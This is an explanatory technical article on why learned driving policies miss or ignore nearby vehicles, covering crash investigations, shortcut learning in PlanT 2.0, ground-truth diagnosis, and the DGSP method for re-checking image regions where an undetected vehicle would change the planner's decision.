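# How learned driving policies miss nearby vehicles, and how their internal representations can be corrected

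## How a learned driving policy takes in other vehicles

A driving policy is a trained model that turns observations of the road into a planned path or into control commands such as steering and braking. The vehicle it drives is called the ego vehicle. To drive safely, the policy needs to represent where other vehicles are, how fast they are moving, and where they will be in a few seconds. Engineers once built most of this representation by hand, as a chain of separate programs. Neural networks now produce much or all of it, which can make failures hard to trace. When the ego vehicle hits another vehicle, it can be hard to tell whether the policy never detected that vehicle, detected it too late, or encoded it internally but didn't use the information.

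The driverless fleet with the best public record, Waymo's, crashes less often than human drivers do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in four US cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. In about 50 million driverless miles, the Waymo cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, though that figure is based on just two crashes. The study counted crashes whatever their cause, so it does not measure perception errors separately, and it leaves out cases where a car missed a vehicle but did not crash. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage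 and other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can compute the same rate for them.

### From sensor data to the brake

For example, a car might be 40 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second, while the ego vehicle approaches at 15 metres per second. Cameras record the car's outline and brake lights. Lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, returns a cloud of 3D points from the car's rear. According to Waymo (2026), lidar provides the geometry of the scene and cameras provide its meaning, with radar used alongside both.

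In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the detector next uses lidar points and camera images to compute each object's pose (its position and heading), class and shape. According to TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops the software, the detector processes each batch of sensor data without using earlier detections. A tracker then links the detections over time, so that each car keeps one identity, and estimates the car's speed from its successive positions. Autoware's *Reference implementation* also includes an interpolator, which uses the tracker's data to fill in when the detector's output suddenly stops, so the system doesn't necessarily lose a tracked car when a frame is dropped.

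Motion prediction estimates where the other car will go. Here the gap closes at 10 metres per second, which leaves four seconds to contact. The planner has to choose a path that avoids contact, and braking at 1.25 metres per second squared is just enough to match the other car's speed in time. Most current planners express the path as waypoints, which are positions the ego vehicle should reach at fixed times. If the waypoints are half a second apart, they are 7.5 metres apart at a steady 15 metres per second, but braking shortens the first three intervals to about 7.3, 7.0 and 6.7 metres. A controller compares the speed implied by these distances with the current speed and applies the brake.

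### Object lists and end-to-end policies

At some point in this chain, the part that perceives passes information to the part that plans. An object-list policy receives this information as a table of nearby vehicles, with their positions, speeds and sizes, and learns only the planning. PlanT, an object-list policy from 2022, turns each vehicle into a token, which is a vector of numbers, and plans from those tokens and the route.

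The list of objects can come from a real detector or from a simulator's own records. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system whose planner reads exact positions, velocities and sizes from the simulator, with no missed or invented objects, so the paper calls its scores an upper bound on what the same planner could achieve with real sensors. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), a small detector network draws boxes on camera frames, filters combine the measurements over time, and the policy receives 29 numbers built from the result. Detection errors can therefore explain a collision by this policy, but not one by the Patronus planner.

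An end-to-end policy learns to turn sensor data into driving as a single task, which *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) described as replacing the chain of modules. The term has since broadened. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a policy as end-to-end if training optimizes its internal parts for the final driving objective, even if it still produces vehicle boxes or maps along the way. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls models without those outputs perception-free.

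Industry practice combines these approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end and passes learned vectors between its components, but also represents objects and road elements explicitly.

### Where a vehicle sits inside UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which is a good model to examine because it is end-to-end but still has recognisable parts. It uses only cameras. An image network processes six camera views, and an encoder rearranges the result into bird's-eye-view features, a grid of 200 by 200 cells centred on the ego vehicle. Each cell is about half a metre wide and holds 256 numbers. The car 40 metres ahead is about 78 cells from the centre and covers roughly nine cells by four, but nothing in the grid marks those cells as a car yet.

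A tracking module then reads the grid using 900 candidate vehicle tokens, vectors that Hu and colleagues call queries. Each query gathers information from the cells by attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network computes, and produces a box and a classification score. If a new candidate scores above 0.4, the module keeps it as the car's token in later frames. The module drops the token once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds.

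The surviving tokens go to a motion module, which forecasts six possible paths for each vehicle over the next six seconds. An extra token, representing the ego vehicle, exchanges information with the others in this module. Combined with the navigation command (left, right or straight on), it becomes the planning token. The planning token draws on the bird's-eye-view grid again, and a small network decodes it into six waypoints covering three seconds. An optimiser then moves the waypoints away from places where a separate occupancy module predicts other road users will be.

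The car ahead can influence the plan through its own token, the grid, or the occupancy map. But the occupancy module builds its map from the vehicle tokens, one layer per token. A car whose score never exceeds 0.39 therefore adds no forecast and no occupied cells, and it can influence the plan only through the grid.

Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the grid seems to have given the planner information about cars the tracker missed. The tracker missed a fast car approaching an intersection in the first of two frames and a stationary car in both, yet the planning token attended strongly to both cars. They interpret this as robustness. However, this is one scene, and a large attention weight does not show that the waypoints would have differed without the car.

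### Imitation and reinforcement

Most of these policies learn by imitation. The training data are recordings of an expert, usually a human driver, and training adjusts the network until its planned path lies close to the one the expert drove. UniAD adds a penalty for collisions:

$$L_{\text{plan}} = \lVert \hat{\tau} - \tilde{\tau} \rVert_2 + 2.5 \sum_{(\omega,\delta)} \omega \, L_{\text{col}}(\hat{\tau}, \delta)$$

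Here $\hat{\tau}$ is the planned path and $\tilde{\tau}$ the expert's, while $L_{\text{col}}$ measures how far other vehicles' boxes overlap an ego box enlarged by $\delta$. The sum uses enlargements of 0, 0.5 and 1 metre, with weights $\omega$ of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, so it also penalises near misses. The known weakness of imitation is distribution shift. Good drivers rarely drift towards the car ahead, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and a policy that does drift ends up in situations its training never covered. Tampuu and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the model drives and the expert supplies the action it should have taken. Simulated experts add another problem, which Guan and colleagues call learner-expert mismatch. An expert with access to the simulator's true state can brake for a car that the student's cameras do not show, and the student then has to imitate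 braking with no visible cause.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the results of its own actions instead of an expert's path. It drives, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the outcome. Progress might add points, for example, and a collision subtract them. Training then makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The 29-number policy learned this way, with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Because the policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, it gets practice at recovering from them. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less common than imitation in end-to-end driving and see it mainly as a complement. Whatever the reward, if a road with a car on it and an empty road produce identical inputs, the policy has no basis for treating them differently.

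### Detection errors, tests and frozen weights

A false negative is a real object that the detector does not report, and a false positive is a reported object that does not exist. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Raising the score threshold removes false positives, which cause needless braking, but it also removes real cars with low scores. The best threshold depends on the type of object. The detector behind the 29-number policy uses 0.40 for pedestrians and 0.10 for stop signs.

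UniAD's tracking recall on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, was 0.467, so its tracker missed more than half of the labelled objects. Recall is probably higher for the car directly ahead, because the figure pools objects at all distances. Tampuu and colleagues similarly object that detection training treats all objects and locations equally, when nearby moving objects matter most. Timing also matters, because if the detector first reports the car ahead two seconds late, the gap has shrunk to 20 metres and the braking needed has doubled.

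An open-loop test runs a policy on recorded driving. The tester compares the policy's plan at each moment with what the human driver did and where the other vehicles went, but the plans don't change what happens in the recording. A closed-loop test runs the policy in a simulation, where its actions determine what it meets next. The two tests can give very different results. UniAD's plans had an average collision rate of 0.31% in open-loop tests on nuScenes. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that it collided in 63.9% of closed-loop runs in NeuroNCAP, a simulator designed to stage emergencies. The two rates are not directly comparable, because nuScenes is mostly ordinary driving.

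Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop tests can reward shortcuts based on the ego vehicle's own motion. If the human driver in the recording has already begun to brake, a policy that receives the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration can score well by continuing to brake, even if it has not detected the car ahead. Closeness to the human's path is also a poor measure of safety. When Hu and colleagues switched on UniAD's occupancy optimiser, the collision rate at one second fell from 0.30% to 0.13%, while the distance from the human's path grew from 0.44 to 0.54 metres.

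A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Freezing a model, or part of one, means holding its weights fixed while something else changes. This is common even in ordinary training. Hu and colleagues kept UniAD's image network frozen throughout, and its bird's-eye-view encoder frozen in the second stage, to save memory. Xiong and colleagues froze whole planners and trained a small separate network to predict collisions from the planners' vehicle and planning tokens. A frozen model still produces new token vectors for each new image, and researchers can read these with a simple classifier (a linear probe), or alter them, without changing the weights.

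### The interface between perception and planning

A planner can act only on the information it receives. Tampuu and colleagues note that once a modular system has reduced the scene to boxes, later modules cannot recover anything the boxes leave out, and the detector's uncertainty is often lost too. They give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network that works from the image could learn to use the reflection, but a planner that receives only object locations could not. Autoware reduces this problem by sending its planning component obstacle points and an occupancy grid as well as the objects. If the detector fails to recognise a car, the planner can still receive it as a cluster of lidar points, though this helps only if the planner uses them.

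End-to-end policies also have an interface, though a less visible one. In the planner that Li and colleagues study, the network compresses a dense grid of image patches from each of four cameras into 16 scene tokens per camera. It then discards the patches, so those 64 tokens are all the visual information the planner gets. When the tokens were trained only on the planning objective, many attended to overlapping regions and carried much the same content. Li and colleagues added a second training task, in which the network predicts the features of a hidden 30% of the patches from the scene tokens alone. They remove the components added for this task after training, so the planner itself is unchanged.

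When its tokens preserved more of the image, the same planner scored 8.00 on a scale based on human ratings, up from 7.71 for a matched baseline, and its average path error over five seconds fell by 10.3%. Both measures average over whole scenes and do not count missed vehicles, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from better encoding of traffic. The planner receives the image only as compressed tokens, so if the compression loses the car ahead, retraining the planner alone cannot recover it.

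## The different ways a vehicle can be missed

A driving policy can miss a vehicle because the sensors never record it, because information about it is lost in compression between the camera and the planner, or because the planner receives that information but doesn't act on it. The right fix depends on where the failure occurs. For example, a better detector won't help if the planner doesn't use its detections.

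### Five failures and a deadline

A detector that first reports a car one metre before impact has not helped, so each definition needs a deadline: the last moment at which the ego vehicle could still avoid the collision. If the ego vehicle can only brake, and the car ahead holds a steady speed, the distance it needs is

$$d = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $a$ the hardest braking available. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle closes on a car 40 metres ahead at 10 metres per second. With braking of 8 metres per second squared it needs 6.25 metres, so the deadline falls about 3.4 seconds after the start. In practice it falls a little earlier, because computers and brakes take time to respond.

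| Failure | What is true up to the deadline | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the input | The input would be the same without the vehicle, because something hides it or the designers left it out | The sensor recording, or the specification of the input |
| Undetected | The sensor data contain the vehicle, but the detector never reports it | The sensor recording and the detector's output |
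| Lost | The system detects the vehicle, then drops it and does not recover it in time | The full history of detections and tracks |
| Mispredicted | The policy represents the vehicle, but forecasts its motion wrongly or corrects the forecast too late | The forecasts, compared with where the vehicle went |
| Ignored | The policy represents the vehicle and its likely motion, but the plan is the same as it would be without the vehicle | A second run with the vehicle removed from the input |

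"Input" here means the input to the whole system. When a policy drives from camera images, a car that appears in the images but that the detector misses counts as undetected. If the policy instead receives a list of objects from a simulator, that list is the input, so no vehicle on it can be undetected.

The definition of "ignored" is deliberately narrow. It excludes a planner that steers around a car but clips its corner, because the planner responded to the car, though not well enough. End-to-end policies are harder to classify because some have no list of detections to inspect. For those, researchers have to look for a representation of the vehicle in the policy's internal vectors.

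### What the crash records establish

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway drove under the side of a semitrailer that was turning across its path. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, who was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's data showed that its cruise control detected no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds before the crash. With the Tesla travelling at 74 mph, the two drivers had a clear view of each other for at most 10.4 seconds, so the cruise control cannot have detected the trailer and then lost it. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

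The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained why in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Automatic emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera system classified objects using a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, and the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. The radar was designed for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track in crossing-path scenarios, and neither car responded effectively.

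The system therefore probably did not detect the trailer, but the camera images that investigators recovered came from an unrelated earlier event, so nobody can check how clearly the trailer appeared on camera. Nobody can tell from logged quantities such as speed and distance to the vehicle ahead whether the trailer produced a weak signal inside the classifier, either. The missed detection was also only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation.

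The Cruise collision is harder to classify. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a robotaxi company in San Francisco, ran into the back of an articulated city bus. Cruise describes the sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The software registered both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section, and the bus slowed. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

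The software kept the hidden section in its representation, but an outdated forecast for that section outweighed the motion of the section in plain view. The filing therefore supports classing the vehicle as mispredicted rather than as detected and then lost. It does not establish whether the software measured the rear section's deceleration correctly. If the software did not, part of the fault lay in tracking.

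Waymo's collisions of 11 December 2023 fit the same definition more closely. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out from the centre turn lane into the lane beside it. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the problem arose when the wheels at the trailing end of a towed vehicle were turned, so that it did not track behind the towing vehicle. A vehicle's heading is usually a good guide to where it will go next, but the pickup's heading was not. Two collisions in a few minutes suggest a systematic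 error rather than a momentary one.

Both recall filings are weaker evidence than the NTSB's investigation. They give the companies' own conclusions without the underlying logs, and both list the cause of the defect as "not reported".

Engineers sometimes design a system to ignore certain vehicles. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a San Antonio highway and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB (2026) found that Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, even if it had detected them. Ford's reason was that sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph, but the Mach-E was going faster than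 both thresholds. Ford's emergency braking is a separate function that also works at higher speeds, but it detected no hazard.

In other filings, perception failures are harder to separate from planning failures. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists, among the conditions for such a collision, that the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The planner did not avoid a pole that the system had represented, but the misleading score came from perception. A later recall covered Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so the cars may have ignored the zone, failed to detect it, or both. Other filings describe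 cars that respond to a hazard too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane.

None of these documents establishes that a system detected a vehicle and then lost track of it, but that doesn't mean such failures are rare. Proving one requires a full track history, which recall filings do not include.

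### Objects left out and signs not used

Researchers can establish more in simulation, because they control what the policy receives. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes policies trained by self-play, in which one policy drives all the moving vehicles and learns from the results. Each vehicle receives the exact positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects. When the researchers tested the policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, they left light poles out of the observations because CARLA's bounding boxes for the poles extend over the lane. The policies occasionally hit the poles, and further training on the same observations would not have revealed them.

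The same policies also hit vehicles whose positions they were given. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. In 14% of them, a vehicle in front or to the side braked and the policy ran into it. The policy received the other vehicle's true state throughout, so these were not detection errors. The counts alone do not show whether the policy mispredicted the braking or ignored the vehicle.

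A researcher can test whether a policy ignores part of its input by removing that part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Sisask and colleagues tested stop lines this way in 63 scenarios where two vehicles would collide at a junction or roundabout if neither slowed down, and only one of them faced a stop line. Hiding the lines changed which vehicle yielded in only one scenario. The policy had the lines in its input, but training had never penalised it for crossing them.

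Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for a similar failure inside RAP, a camera-based planner. They edited stop signs, speed-limit signs and school-zone signs into road images. These signs changed RAP's planned path no more than a sign with no traffic meaning did. The researchers then compared the encoder's features with and without a sign, using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to their main directions of variation. The features looked different, and the researchers concluded that the encoder registers signs but the planner does not use them.

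The evidence that the planner does not respond to signs is good, but the evidence that the encoder recognises them is weaker, because almost any edit to an image will change an encoder's features. The comparison shows that the sign's pixels affected the features, but not that the features distinguish a stop sign from a blank board of the same size. A linear probe trained to make that distinction would be a better test.

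### Shortcut learning

A policy may ignore other vehicles because of shortcut learning, in which it relies on an easier cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. One such cue is the ego vehicle's own motion, and Guan and colleagues warn that a policy can get good open-loop scores by relying on it. If human drivers begin to brake at one recorded moment in a hundred, a policy that continues its current motion is about right at the other 99 but fails when it should start to brake.

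RAP's response to pedestrians suggests this kind of dependence. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers inserted pedestrians into the road in 144 scenes. At 3 metres per second, RAP planned to stop before the pedestrian in 48.6% of the scenes, although stopping was physically possible in all of them. When the researchers changed one input so that the ego vehicle appeared to be braking already at 2 metres per second squared, the figure rose to 96.5%. They take this as proof that RAP can stop but does not produce enough braking from the image alone.

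But a car that continued braking at that rate would stop within 2.25 metres whether or not a pedestrian was there. Testing the same altered input on an empty road would show how much of the increase was due to the pedestrian. The training data could also explain the weak braking. The researchers checked 103,173 scenes from nuPlan, the recorded driving data used for training, and found no deceleration above 4.84 metres per second squared.

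The most detailed recent evidence on shortcuts comes from *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), which updates the PlanT object-list policy and examines the new version for weaknesses. The policy receives exact object positions from CARLA, so the researchers could move or rotate one object and see how the plan changed. It drives well by the usual measures. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short test routes, it had a driving score of 92.4, against 97.0 for the rule-based expert it learned to imitate.

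Gerstenecker and colleagues left the ego vehicle's speed out of the input because including it in early trials made the policy drive worse overall. They attributed this to causal confusion, in which a model treats something correlated with the expert's action as its cause. The policy still learned other shortcuts, including one based on the ego vehicle's heading. The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the road is clear, and the training data contain only successful manoeuvres, so a car already angled towards the other lane nearly always had a clear road in training. The researchers rotated the ego vehicle by hand in four scenes where oncoming traffic blocked the way. In all four, the predicted speed jumped to that of regular driving at about 10 to 15 degrees, even though the oncoming cars were still in the input. Training on shifted and rotated positions had reduced this effect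 but not removed it.

Another shortcut involved a parked car that pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The expert's planned positions extend two seconds ahead, so they already include the braking shortly before the parked car moves. PlanT 2.0 learned to recognise the scene and slow down before the car moved. CARLA times the car's move according to the ego vehicle's speed, so early braking delays it, and the ego vehicle can end up closer to the still-parked car than it ever was in training. At distances below 6 metres, the policy predicted normal driving at 36 km/h and hit the car, even though its input included the car's exact position throughout.

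Leaving out speed, an input that encourages a shortcut, can also deprive a policy of information it needs for braking. PlanT 2.0's input does not show whether the vehicle has already stopped. When the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They suggest that the policy inferred the vehicle's speed from the limit.

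Some of these shortcuts may be specific to CARLA, where a policy can recognize the cut-in scene from the layout of parked cars. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that camera-based policies trained in CARLA would probably share many of the problems, because the causes lie in the training data and the expert. This is plausible, but they tested only a policy with perfect object information.

### Diagnosis by supplying the truth

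In a simulator, a tester can often find the failure behind a collision by replacing parts of the system's information with the truth and running the scene again:

1. Repeat the original run several times, to confirm that the collision is not a fluke.
2. Replace the detector's output with a true list of the vehicles in the sensors' view. If the collision disappears, the vehicle was undetected or lost, and the track history shows which.
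3. Add vehicles that the sensors could not have registered. If the collision disappears only now, the vehicle was outside the input.
4. Replace the forecasts with the vehicles' true future motion. If this prevents the collision, the vehicle was mispredicted.
5. If the collision remains, remove the vehicle from the input. If the plan does not change, the policy ignored it. If the plan does change, the policy responded badly, or nothing could have prevented the collision.

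Gerstenecker and colleagues used similar reasoning when PlanT 2.0 clipped obstacles while returning to its lane. They attributed the clipping to the planned path, because the expert uses the same controller and does not clip the obstacles. Their work also shows that a "true" list contains only the kinds of objects its designers include. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit roadside fences because fences were not among the objects it received.

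True future motion is harder to supply than true positions. A recording of the collision shows what other vehicles did when the ego vehicle failed to brake. If the ego vehicle brakes this time, they may behave differently, and in the cut-in scene the parked car's timing depends on the ego vehicle's speed. The tester needs traffic with fixed movements or a simulator that recalculates the future at every step. Many end-to-end policies have no obvious place to insert true positions or future motion.

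Even with a suitable simulator, the procedure can mislead when two parts both fail. If a detector misses a car that the planner would have ignored anyway, giving the planner the true object list does not prevent the collision, so the tester may conclude that detection was fine. The San Antonio crash followed this pattern. A perfect object list would not have made Ford's cruise control brake at 74.7 mph, yet the NTSB counted the system's inability to detect the stationary car as a contributing factor. The same list might have triggered the emergency braking.

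The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let $D$, $F$ and $P$ stand for the detector, the forecasts and the planner, each equal to 1 if it works in this scene and 0 if it fails. As a simplification, the ego vehicle avoids the collision only if

$$D \times F \times P = 1$$

The procedure keeps each true input in place while adding the next, so the collision disappears only when the last broken part is fixed, and the parts fixed earlier may also have failed. To separate the detector from the forecasts, the tester needs four runs, pairing either the detector's object list or the true list with either the system's forecasts or the true forecasts. If only the run with both true inputs avoids the collision, both parts failed. In the run with the detector's list and true forecasts, the tester must supply futures only for vehicles that the detector reported. Otherwise, the future path of a missed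 car reveals that the car exists, which accidentally corrects the detector's error.

If all four runs end in a collision, the planner is the likely cause, but the tester cannot tell whether the other parts work without repeating the runs with a planner known to handle the scene, such as a simulator's expert. The parts are also not fully independent. A planner trained on a noisy detector's output may drive worse with perfect detections, because they differ from its training data.

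The Cruise collision shows that one miss can also fit two categories. A true object list would include the hidden front section of the bus at its real, falling speed. Supplying that list would probably have prevented the collision, in which case the procedure would classify the front section as outside the input. Cruise, however, blamed prediction. Both accounts can be right, because either a view of the front section or a better forecast from the rear section alone could have made the car brake in time.

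## When a missed vehicle changes the driving decision

Recall gives equal weight to every missed vehicle, meaning one that the detector did not report, but many misses do not affect what the ego vehicle does next. Missing a parked car on a side street lowers recall as much as missing a slow car directly ahead, even though only the slow car is a reason to brake. A researcher can test whether a miss is decision-relevant by adding the missing vehicle to the planner's input and checking whether the action changes. To test for an ignored vehicle, the researcher instead removes a vehicle that is already in the input.

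### The decision-sensitivity field

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, apply this test to vehicles that may or may not exist. They define a decision-sensitivity field:

$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

$S$ is the scene, the set of objects on the planner's list. The planner $\pi$ is a fixed rule that turns a scene into an action, so $\pi(S)$ is the current action. $x$ is a possible state for one more object and consists of its distance, sideways position and time to collision. $S \cup \{o_x\}$ is the scene with a hypothetical object $o_x$ added in that state. The field contains every state in which one extra object would change the action. A missed vehicle is decision-relevant if its state lies in the field.

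For example, suppose the ego vehicle closes at 10 metres per second on any car in its lane, and the planner brakes hard if any car requires a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared. The required deceleration is $v^2/(2d)$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ the distance. A detected car at 60 metres requires only 0.83, so the planner does not brake hard. A missed car at 20 metres requires 2.5, so detecting it would trigger hard braking. The requirement is exactly 2 at 25 metres, so a missed car changes the decision only if it is 25 metres away or closer. A missed car at 30 metres requires 1.67 and does not change the decision yet, but it will half a second later if the gap keeps closing at the same rate.

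The field also depends on what the detector has already found. If the list included another car at 22 metres, the planner would already be braking hard. It would have no stronger action available, so the field would be empty, and missing the car at 20 metres would not change its decision, even though that car is nearer.

A bigger limitation is that the definition relies on the planner's behavior, even when that behavior is wrong. If a planner ignores a vehicle, adding that vehicle doesn't change the action, so the miss doesn't count as decision-relevant, however dangerous it is. Ford's cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles at highway speeds, so the stopped Honda in the San Antonio crash was outside the field at every distance. An empty field can therefore mean either that no extra vehicle would matter or that the planner is defective.

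### Looking again where a vehicle would matter

Pham and colleagues use the field to choose which parts of a camera image deserve a closer look. Running a detector on full-resolution images is expensive for a car's computer, while shrinking the images loses small and distant objects. Many existing methods save computation by re-examining the detections from a shrunken image, but a missed car leaves no detection to re-examine. Their alternative, Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP), works in five steps:

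1. **Draft detection.** A small detector, YOLOv8s, processes the image at 320 pixels on its long side. The planner chooses a provisional action from the result.
2. **Hypothetical objects.** DGSP tests a car-sized object at points on a grid, from 12.5 to 70 metres ahead and up to 6 metres to either side. It finds the points where the object would change the action, projects them into the image and draws one rectangle around them.
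3. **Support.** DGSP finds the detections that the current action rests on. For a planner that only brakes, these are all the objects that would each justify the current level of braking.
4. **High-resolution checks.** The same detector runs on the rectangle and on the areas around the support, at the scale of a 960-pixel image. The new detections replace the draft ones in those areas.
5. **Repetition.** The planner chooses again, and DGSP recomputes the field and the support. It stops when it has already checked every area they call for, or after three rounds.

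The method has to check the support because the draft can contain false positives as well as misses. If a false positive triggers hard braking, the field is empty, so a method that checked only the field would never check the false positive. Removing it reduces the braking and creates a new field that may contain a real car, so the method has to repeat the check.

In the example above, the draft contains only the car at 60 metres. The field covers the nearest 25 metres of the lane, and the high-resolution check finds the car at 20 metres. The planner now brakes hard, the field becomes empty, and the newly found car becomes the support. DGSP checks the area around that car if the first check did not cover it, and then stops.

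The planner in the main experiments is more cautious than the one in the example. It considers objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the ego vehicle's path and up to 80 metres ahead. For each one it computes a required deceleration, capped at 9:

$$a = \max\left(\frac{v^2}{2(r - 2 - 0.4v)},\ \frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2(r-2)}\right)$$

In this formula, $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed and $r$ is the distance. The 2 is a safety gap in metres and the 0.4 is a reaction time in seconds. The first term is the braking needed to stop before reaching the object if it were stationary. The planner slows down if the largest requirement is at least 1.0 and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5. At 15 metres per second, the detected car at 60 metres requires about 2.2, so the planner slows down. At that speed, it brakes hard only for objects within about 40 metres.

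### The exactness theorem

Pham and colleagues prove that when DGSP stops because nothing is left to check, it returns the same action as high-resolution detection on the whole image would. The proof needs four conditions:

- **Insertion stability.** If objects outside the field cannot change the action one at a time, they cannot change it together.
- **Certifying support.** Removing any detections outside the support leaves the action unchanged, even if one object from outside the field is added at the same time.
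- **Locality.** The detector finds the same objects in a cropped area, with the same boxes and states, as it would find there when processing the whole image.
- **Coverage.** Every object that whole-image detection would place in the final field has the centre of its box in an area that DGSP has checked.

The proof compares DGSP's final list with the list from whole-image detection. By locality, the two lists match inside the checked areas, so DGSP's list can differ only by containing unchecked draft detections or lacking objects outside those areas. The unchecked detections are not part of the support, so removing them does not change the action. By coverage, the missing objects are outside the field, so by insertion stability, adding all of them does not change the action either.

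The first two conditions hold exactly for planners whose action is set by the single most demanding object, such as the braking planner, and for planners that choose from a fixed set of trajectories and score each by its worst object. Insertion stability fails for a planner that adds up the demands of different objects. For example, two missed cars that each reach 60% of the braking threshold would together trigger braking, though neither would alone. Learned planners can combine objects in many ways, so the theorem does not in general cover them.

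Locality and coverage hold only approximately on real images. Cropping removes context and cuts off objects at the edge. Only 63% to 73% of the detections in cropped areas closely matched one from the whole image. The grid of hypothetical cars is also finite, and a truck can matter at a position where a car would not. DGSP does not check either condition while it runs. When the researchers replaced both approximations with near-ideal versions, agreement with whole-image detection rose to between 99.7% and 99.9%.

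Even a perfect match would only reproduce the high-resolution detector's decision, so if that detector also misses a car, the car remains missed even though the theorem holds.

### Agreement, cost and closed-loop braking

The main tests used front-camera recordings from the public collections nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Argoverse-HD. In the results below, the reference is the same detector running on the whole image at 960 pixels. A braking episode is a stretch of driving in which the true positions of other road users required the planner to brake. A system misses the episode if it never brakes during it.

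| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames where the draft's action matches the reference | 92.7% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| Frames where DGSP's action matches the reference | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| DGSP's pixels, as a share of the reference's | 22% | 25% | 27% |
| Decision-relevant objects missed by the draft that DGSP finds | 41.5% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| The same objects, found by the reference | 43.3% | 55.5% | 74.5% |
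| Braking episodes missed by DGSP | 48 of 147 | 42 of 190 | 36 of 71 |
| Braking episodes missed by the reference | 45 of 147 | 34 of 190 | 34 of 71 |

Most frames require no braking, which makes high agreement easier to reach. A harder test uses only frames that require braking and where the draft missed the object that required the hardest braking. On those frames, DGSP matched the reference 88% to 94% of the time. Shrinking the whole image to 512 pixels, which uses slightly more pixels than DGSP, gave 75% to 81%. The reference is itself slightly unstable, and its action stayed the same on only 98.7% to 99.2% of frames when the researchers shifted the image by one pixel.

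The lower rows of the table matter more for missed vehicles. On nuScenes, DGSP and the reference each failed to find more than half of the decision-relevant objects that the draft had missed. When the researchers deleted the draft's detections of decision-relevant objects, DGSP recovered 93% to 97% of them. So the field usually directs the detector to the right place, but the detector often cannot recognise what is there. DGSP also missed slightly more braking episodes than the reference, but had 32% to 40% fewer false ones.

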